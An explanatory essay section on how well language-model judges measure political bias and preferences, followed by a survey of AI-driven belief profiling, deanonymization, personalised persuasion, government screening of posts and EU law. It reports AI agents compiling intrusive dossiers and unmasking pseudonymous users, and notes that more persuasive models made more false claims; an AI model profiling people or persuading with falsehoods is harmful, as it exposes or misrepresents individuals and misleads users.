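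Anthropic also correlated the graders' overall scores for the chatbots. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's scores was 0.86. Because there were only six chatbots, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.98.

The disagreements reveal more about what the graders measure. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. The two graders had the same instructions but apparently applied different standards of even-handedness. Part of the gap may be technical, since Claude's grades came from token probabilities and GPT-5's from its printed answers.

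Users' impressions measure something different. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because a chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties and still sound left-leaning when someone asks it an ordinary question.

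### Predicting one user's preferences

A personalised judge reads a profile of a user and predicts which answer that user would prefer. This requires two inferences about the user's beliefs: what the user values, and then how those values apply to a new text.

A personalised judge may gain little from a profile that contains only demographics and political views. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, predicting people's survey answers from that information worked barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Preferences between texts may be more or less predictable than survey answers, but a personalised judge should still have to outperform the same judge without the profile.

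Showing a model a few of the user's past choices doesn't necessarily help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Examples of researchers' preferences improved the results for some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' explanations suggested that they often relied on simple rules based on, for example, which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

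Rules like that are easy to find by accident. Suppose a judge sees five of a user's past choices between two texts. A rule that has nothing to do with the user's taste will match all five with probability 1/32. If the judge could consider 40 such rules, such as "prefers the shorter one" or "prefers the one with an example", we should expect at least one to match all five by chance.

### The case against trusting agreement

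The usual evidence that a language model works as a judge is that its grades correlate with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this evidence is weak, because the human grades may not be valid either and researchers rarely check which aspect of those grades the judge matches.

Their main example is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that asked whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three papers that tested judges on these summaries, one gave the judge that definition along with irrelevant material, one wrote its own, and one gave none. The papers also used different scales, including 1–3 and 1–100. If the judge's fluency scores correlate with the human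 ones despite these differences, both could reflect a general impression that the summary is good rather than its fluency.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite research by Hu and others in which judges confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, and often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's. This is the halo effect, and it undermines discriminant validity.

Some questions also have more than one reasonable answer. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether a joke about a senator is politically biased, and each might accept the other's answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows that ignoring this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

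Suppose raters have to label 100 answers as biased or unbiased, and either label is defensible for 40 of them. Judge A labels 57 of the 60 clear answers correctly and matches the raters on 20 of the other 40, for 77% agreement. Judge B labels 50 of the clear answers correctly, but it labels the unclear ones "unbiased", as the raters usually do, and so matches them on 32 of the 40, for 82% agreement. Standard validation would select B for its higher agreement, even though B mislabels ten clear answers and A mislabels three. In Guerdan and colleagues' tests, the judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct answers.

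### Whether a judge only has to be useful

These problems may matter less to a developer who only needs the judge to pick good outputs. Suppose a developer has 100 answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores correlate with quality at only about 0.71, but the answer with the highest score will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 2.5 for the best of the 100. This is much better than choosing at random, and the developer can get this benefit without knowing what a score of 7 means.

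But the calculation assumes the errors are random. If the judge adds a point to every answer that leans left, the developer will keep selecting left-leaning answers, and training a model on those scores could make it lean left too. Comparing more answers would make this worse, because the highest-scoring answer would be more likely to lean left.

Ranking also isn't enough when someone has to decide what to accept. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 100% of the strong proposals but only 5.4% of those that experts considered weak, so using it to screen proposals would let nearly all of them through. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of weak proposals it identified to 55.6%, but lowered the share of strong ones it recognised to 74.4%.

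A judge's consistency doesn't show that it is useful, so usefulness needs separate evidence. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends testing separately whether a judge's output is valid, how the judge behaves on clones, and whether it is useful for the intended task. In the paper's 102-row study, every test on clones passed, but both strict tests of usefulness failed.

### Performance depends on what the judge measures

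A judge can grade one quality of a text well and another badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had language models take the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and had both human examiners and GPT-4o grade their answers. GPT-4o's grades for style and language were broadly similar to the examiners'. Its grades for legal substance were much higher, because it overlooked many weaknesses that the examiners found. GPT-4o gave 90 points to Claude's work and 85 to the much weaker work of Bielik, a Polish model.

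TASTE tests something harder, because nobody can look up the right answer. Ten safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident.

The best model, Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. The margin of error is about ±10 points, so its performance was barely distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing, including some that do very well on other benchmarks. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The figure was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the pairs.

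Part of the problem seems to be that the models often focused on how well each proposal answered the question Claude wrote it for, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it got only about four of the 18 right.

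The order of the proposals mattered too. Swapping them changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The human benchmark also has weaknesses. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, which is much harder to resolve. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. The labels are therefore evidence of what a small group of researchers prefers after a short look and a discussion, and may not predict which projects would turn out well.

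### Checks to run on a judge

As with stance scores, the easiest check is to hide the text's source, including the name of any model that wrote it, then add a false source and see how much the grades change. The writing itself will still contain clues to its source. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated negative traits with people described as dialect speakers and with people who wrote in dialect. In one of its two tasks, the explicit label had the larger effect in 70% of the cases where the two effects differed significantly.

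To test whether the judge favors one side, a researcher can reverse a text's stance while keeping the rest of its argument the same. For example, two versions of a text could describe the same study of AI regulation, with the same methods and sample size but opposite results. The judge should give both versions the same grade for quality of evidence. If the pro-regulation version scores 0.7 points higher on average across 200 such pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error is about ±0.3, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing the stance works better than comparing real arguments from each side, because one side's arguments may be better.

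The model should also rate stance and quality in separate calls. When one prompt asks for both, the model writes the stance rating first, and that rating can affect the quality grade because each new token depends on the ones before it. Separate calls prevent this, but the stance expressed in the text can still influence the grade, so the swap test is still necessary.

Finally, each quality that the judge grades needs its own comparison with human graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, does much of this. Its judge scores answers on ten qualities, including correctness of the result, application of the law, and terminology, without being shown who wrote them. On a subset of the answers, the benchmark compares the judge with several human graders, with reruns of itself, and with five other models. For a measure of political bias, the human graders should include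 people from across the political spectrum, and the results should show how well the judge agrees with each group.

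## Profiling, targeted persuasion and surveillance

A language model's score of what a person believes can harm that person whether the score is right or wrong. The stakes are lower when a model grades a chatbot's answers, where a mistake may leave the developer with a slightly worse chatbot.

### Exposure and misattribution

An accurate inference can expose something a person chose not to reveal. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that writes a dossier on someone using only sources anyone can query online, and tried it on volunteers. The agent worked out that one volunteer's new relationship had probably begun before the previous one ended. The volunteer confirmed that this "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent also linked someone to their father, although neither had ever written publicly that they were related.

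An inaccurate inference attributes a belief to someone who doesn't hold it. Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic characteristics, and sold the results for targeted advertising. One man learned that it had assigned him a high affinity for a particular party, took offence and sued. The case reached the EU Court of Justice as *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023). The company hadn't shared his label with anyone or based it on anything he had written.

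More accurate methods make fewer mistakes about what people believe, but they also expose more of the beliefs people actually hold. A more valid score therefore isn't necessarily safer for the people it describes.

### When few people hold the view

Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 people hold some view, and a model reads everyone's posts to find them. The model flags 90% of the people who hold the view (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of the people who don't (its specificity).

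| | Hold the view | Don't hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |

The model is right about 95% of people, but only 900 of the 50,850 people it flags hold the view, which is under 2%.

An advertiser selling a book to people who hold this view needs only a small average improvement. Advertising only to the flagged group would reach 900 of the 1,000 likely buyers for about 5% of the cost of advertising to everyone, and the other 49,950 people flagged would see an ad that doesn't interest them. But an official deciding whom to refuse a visa needs to be right about each person. Refusing everyone in the flagged group would wrongly exclude about 55 people for each one who held the view.

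If a model flags 90% of people who hold a view and 5% of those who don't, then by Bayes' rule a flag multiplies the odds that someone holds the view by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. When 1 person in 1,000 holds the view, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 18:999, so it is right about 2% of the time. The same flag would be right 67% of the time if 10% of people held the view, and 95% of the time if half did.

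This is a good reason to be careful with accuracy figures from balanced test sets. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested party inference on about 1,000 Reddit users from each side. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but if someone used the same model to look for a small minority, a much larger share of the people it flagged would be flagged wrongly.

The specificity would have to be about 99.91% for even half of the flagged people to hold the view held by 0.1% of people. A second model with the same error rates as the first could help. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, about a quarter of the people flagged by both would hold the view. But models often misclassify the same texts, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

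Human review has similar limits. At ten minutes per person, checking everyone flagged would take about 8,500 hours, and the reviewers would be reading the same posts as the model. If the model misclassified a joke because the joke depended on a conversation that isn't in the file, the reviewers may well misread it too.

### From posts to a profile

In *Beyond Memorization*, the study that drew attention to this risk, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess eight attributes of each user, including age, location, income and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95%. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

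In one example, someone complained about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Tools that remove personal details from text didn't prevent such guesses, because they left in regional slang and other indirect clues.

Staab and colleagues created the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine, so the 85% measures agreement with careful readers, as in the tests on congressional tweets. This probably doesn't matter much for location, since people rarely lie about their city when they complain about their commute. Readers are a weaker check on political views, which weren't among the eight attributes.

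In later work on political alignment, Lee and colleagues found that some of the clues are cultural. Models were more confident when texts contained words like "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift", which have become politically charged. Someone who avoids politics online may still reveal their likely party, though a model may mislabel a Republican who loves Taylor Swift.

In 2025, a small project applied this kind of profiling to AI commentators on Twitter. The developers started from about 50 accounts and used data on who followed whom to find other influential ones. A model then read up to 1,000 tweets from each account, searched the web, and estimated the person's "P(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. The developers published the results on a leaderboard. They also sorted about 740 accounts into groups, including one called "The High P(doom)ers".

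Many prominent commentators have stated a P(doom) in public, so the model may only have had to retrieve theirs. For the rest, it had to infer a figure from their tweets or from the views of similar people. A leaderboard should distinguish these cases, because readers could easily mistake an inferred figure for a stated one. The developers called the estimates rough and didn't report checking them with the people concerned.

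Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

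Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide. They also point out that a guess is likely to be wrong if few of the people being searched for can be found. Suppose the agent runs on 1,000 accounts, and only 100 belong to people it could identify. If it names 67% of those correctly, and names the wrong person for 7.4% of all the accounts, it will produce 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones, and its precision will fall from 90% to below 50%.

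Identifying the person behind an account makes both harms worse. People may be more candid under a pseudonym because it reduces the social penalty for an unpopular view, so linking the account to their name exposes opinions they had good reason to keep separate from it. If the link is wrong, the account's opinions are attributed to someone else. Errors in the name and the inferred stance also compound. If the name is right 90% of the time and the stance 80%, and the errors are unrelated, both are right only 72% of the time.

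In the most recent results, from December 2026, Paleka and colleagues found that AI agents matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about volunteers' family, relationships and location, at one eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers also read dossiers about themselves, rated them as highly accurate, and estimated that each represented a median of 30 hours of human work. Besides searching the web, the agents guessed the addresses of unlisted web pages, for example, and inferred time zones from the timestamps that programmers' software adds to their code.

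Asking the subjects works especially well for facts like an address or a sibling's name. An overall rating of a dossier doesn't show how accurate its claims about beliefs are, because twenty correct facts about someone's career could outweigh one mistaken remark about their politics.

The expense of profiling used to protect most people from it. US lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity", meaning that public information can be effectively private because collecting it takes too much work. When profiling costs a few dollars per person, an organisation can afford to profile people it would never have paid an investigator to look into.

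### Whether a profile helps to persuade

Political campaigns and advertisers want profiles because they hope to tailor their messages. Experiments disagree about how much tailoring helps.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides the most favourable early evidence. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, ChatGPT wrote messages to suit a psychological profile, such as a personality trait or a political ideology. Some messages advertised products and others argued for action on climate change. Messages that fitted the reader's profile had significantly more influence than those that weren't personalised.

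*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reached a similar conclusion using ten real political ads from Facebook in the UK. A language model scored how well each ad would appeal to people who are high in openness to experience, one of the Big Five traits. Participants (440 in the first study and 804 in a repeat) answered a questionnaire about their own openness and rated how persuasive they found the ads. The researchers measured the mismatch between a person and an ad as

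mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness score)|

This predicted the ratings even after they accounted for how open the person was and how the ad scored.

Two studies of political issues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write a message for each participant on the spot, with that person's details in the prompt. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones were only about as persuasive as the generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a generic message with a customised one and with messages that encouraged people to think the issue through by interacting with the model. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

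These results may conflict less than they seem to. In the study of Facebook ads, people rated how persuasive an ad was, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds. Someone might find an ad convincing because they already agree with it.

The measured benefit of matching also depends on what matched messages are compared with. Suppose a good generic message moves a reader by 5 points on a 100-point scale, a matched message also moves them by 5, and a mismatched one moves them by 3. Comparing matched with mismatched messages would show a benefit of 2 points, while comparing matched with generic messages would show none. Both results would be correct, but a campaign that already has a good generic message would gain nothing from the profiles.

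The type of profile also differed. Hackenburg and Margetts tested demographic attributes, with one model and one way of prompting it, and wrote that their result might be a lower bound. After Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz criticised the study, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it didn't show that personalisation can't work.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a much larger effect in conversation. Each of the 900 American participants had a short, structured online debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. The 95%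 confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the information, GPT-4 wasn't detectably more persuasive than a person, and human debaters didn't seem to benefit from having it.

The largest experiment suggests that personalisation usually adds little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training models to persuade, or prompting them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence, had much larger effects, although the more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

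The British result deserves more weight as an estimate of the average effect, because its sample is much larger and it covers many more issues and models. Salvi and colleagues' interval includes effects much smaller than the headline figure. But even an effect of less than one percentage point can matter to a campaign. If tailoring persuades an extra 0.5% of a million readers, that is 5,000 people, though the campaign won't know which ones.

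Most of these experiments also used what participants had said about themselves. A campaign that infers traits from posts will get some wrong, and this should reduce the benefit. Suppose a message tailored to a two-way trait does 1 point better than a generic message when the inference is right, and 1 point worse when it is wrong. The average gain is

accuracy × 1 − (1 − accuracy) × 1

With perfect information, this is 1 point. It falls to 0.7 points at 85% accuracy and 0.3 at 65%. The loss is smaller if a wrong guess does no harm.

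### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-controlled accounts to post over 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users didn't know that they were in an experiment. Some comments were generic. Others were tailored to the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second language model had inferred from their posting history.

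On this forum, users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, personalised comments earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones about 17%, and those by human commenters about 3%. The one-point difference between personalised and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so the draft provides no real evidence that the inferred attributes helped, which agrees with the large British experiment.

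The comparison with people is harder to interpret because ordinary users choose which posts to answer, and many write only a line or two. A delta also shows only that someone publicly said their view had changed, which they might do partly out of politeness. The researchers didn't ask the users about themselves, so nobody knows how often the inferred attributes were right.

When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious. The accounts had used invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission, which had approved a different plan. The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if users didn't know about it, but they later decided not to publish the results.

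Their argument has some merit, since people may respond differently if they know a comment comes from an AI. But it applies only to the deception, not to the profiling. The researchers could have recruited people who agreed to let a model read their old posts, as Paleka and colleagues did, and then asked them whether the model had described them correctly.

### Governments that read posts

The US government has expanded its use of social media to decide who may enter or stay in the country. In June 2025, the State Department announced that it would review the online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and told applicants to make their profiles public. In December 2025, it extended the policy to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides many applications from people already in the country, announced in 2025 that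 it would consider antisemitic and "anti-American" views.

It is less clear how much of this reading AI does. In March 2025, Axios reported, citing unnamed officials, that the State Department was starting an AI-assisted programme called "Catch and Revoke" to review student visa holders' accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Three labour unions sued in October 2025, alleging that the government was using AI and other automated tools to monitor people's viewpoints. In a separate case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. That ruling doesn't establish how accurate any AI system was.

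In June 2025, news organisations reported that the State Department had instructed officers to look for hostility towards US citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. Even a model that read perfectly would struggle to apply these criteria, because someone could despise the government and love the culture, or criticise an institution for betraying the founding principles. A single "hostility" score would conflate these attitudes, the same defect as in a rubric that gives high marks for several different views of AI.

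The instructions also reportedly said that officers could interpret a private account as an attempt to hide something. But an applicant might keep an account private to avoid a stalker or an employer, or because they don't want strangers reading it. Interpreting privacy this way treats missing data as evidence of hostility, which is worse than scoring silence as a 5.

Screening also changes what people write. Applicants who know that officials will read their posts have a strong reason to delete critical ones and add friendly ones. Those with the most to hide have the strongest reason, so officials may mostly flag people who were careless or didn't think they had anything to hide. The posts would also become a poorer guide to belief for anyone else who studies them.

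The US government also buys data about people. According to a presentation to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel told lawmakers in March 2026 that the Justice Department buys commercially available information for use in law enforcement operations. His statement wasn't specifically about posts. Common Dreams reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration wanted to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement more access to CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database that includes social media activity, addresses, phone records and licence plates. The plan would widen the agency's access to people's posts, but that isn't the same as using a model to score their beliefs.

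Agencies would need suitable models, and some AI companies restrict this use. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, an article for the advocacy group EPIC, Scott (2026) cites a New York Times report that talks between Anthropic and the Department of Defense collapsed after Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans. Chatbots' refusals offer only partial protection. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked directly for help profiling people's politics on a large scale, described suitable methods in general terms but declined to write a working program.

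Politicians can monitor their allies too. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built largely with Claude. The Washington Sun found its code online and reported that the program went through 114,647 posts, mostly by House members and journalists, over about six weeks. It tracked factions among the Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries, and logged which members defended him. Jeffries' office said he hadn't known about the program and had never used its material.

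Members of Congress post in public to influence leaders like Jeffries, so reading their posts hardly invades their privacy. But a log of who defended him could still mislead, because a member who posted nothing might be disloyal, might have been on a plane, or might have defended him on television.

### The law on inferred beliefs

European law protects inferred beliefs as well as stated ones. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Exceptions include explicit consent, data the person has "manifestly made public", and some scientific research.

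In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Lithuania required some people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. Readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name. By the same reasoning, posts about football and music should fall under Article 9 if a company uses them to infer which party someone supports.

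In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. So a company can't defend a political profile by arguing that its model is too inaccurate to reveal anything.

The exception for public data is narrow. Someone who posts "I'm a socialist" for anyone to read has probably made that opinion public, but not necessarily every other opinion a model can infer from their account. In a case Max Schrems brought against Meta (C-446/21, 2024), the court held that mentioning his sexual orientation at a public event didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation for advertising.

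Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. If an employer rejected applicants because of a belief score from an outside company, that company might therefore be responsible under Article 22 too.

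A stricter EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Advertisers can use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They can't use profiling based on political opinions or the other sensitive categories at all. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. The regulation covers advertising, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that argues for its own leanings when a user asks about an election.

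The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as a person's face. It also bans some kinds of social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It contains no general ban on inferring political opinions from text, so the GDPR would be the main legal constraint on a company that infers people's politics from their posts.

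The Act permits some other uses but classes them as high-risk and requires safeguards such as documentation, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. High-risk systems include those that help to examine visa applications and those designed to influence how people vote. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

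The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 9. The First Amendment limits what the government can do about a person's opinions but places few limits on private companies that infer them. In March 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general asked Congress to require warrants for federal access to Americans' digital data (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance*, 2026). They also wanted agencies to delete unlawfully collected information and related AI models. Their letter mentioned the proposed Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 as a possible start (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026).

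### Research on public opinion

A ban on inferring beliefs from text would also stop useful research. Researchers can't go back to March 2020 to run a new survey, but they can use posts from that month to study how quickly opinion about lockdowns changed, or what arguments people gave.

The group that mapped AI commentators also tried something like this. They had GPT-5 extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each of two social networks, Bluesky (mostly left-wing users) and Truth Social (mostly right-wing users), then looked for points on which both sides agreed. The results don't attribute beliefs to named people. They also aren't very reliable, since the developers found that GPT-5 sometimes took a joke literally and cited the post for the opposite of what its writer meant. These mistakes slightly distort a summary of opinion rather than misrepresenting a named person, as they would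 on a leaderboard.

Research on groups can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in decisions about individuals. If a researcher knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate what share of people hold a view from the share that it flags:

estimated share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, the model flagged 5.085% of people. The formula gives (0.05085 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true share of people who hold the view, even though over 98% of the people flagged didn't hold it.

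This works only if the researcher knows the error rates very precisely. Suppose the researcher assumes a specificity of 95% but the actual figure is 94.9%. The model will flag about 5.185% of people, and the estimate will be 0.22%, more than double the true figure. For a view that half the population holds, the same mistake would change the estimate only from 50% to 50.1%. Inference from posts is therefore much better suited to measuring common opinions than to counting extremists. The estimate also describes only the people whose posts the researcher collected, and they may not represent the wider population.

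The GDPR's research exception reflects the value of such work but requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than necessary. For studies that need individual scores, researchers can ask permission first, as Joseph and colleagues did when they asked survey respondents for their Twitter handles. They can then also compare the scores with what people say they believe. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, particularly if their views are unpopular. For studies of groups, researchers can drop the names before scoring, publish only totals for groups large enough to hide any one member, and delete the individual scores afterwards.
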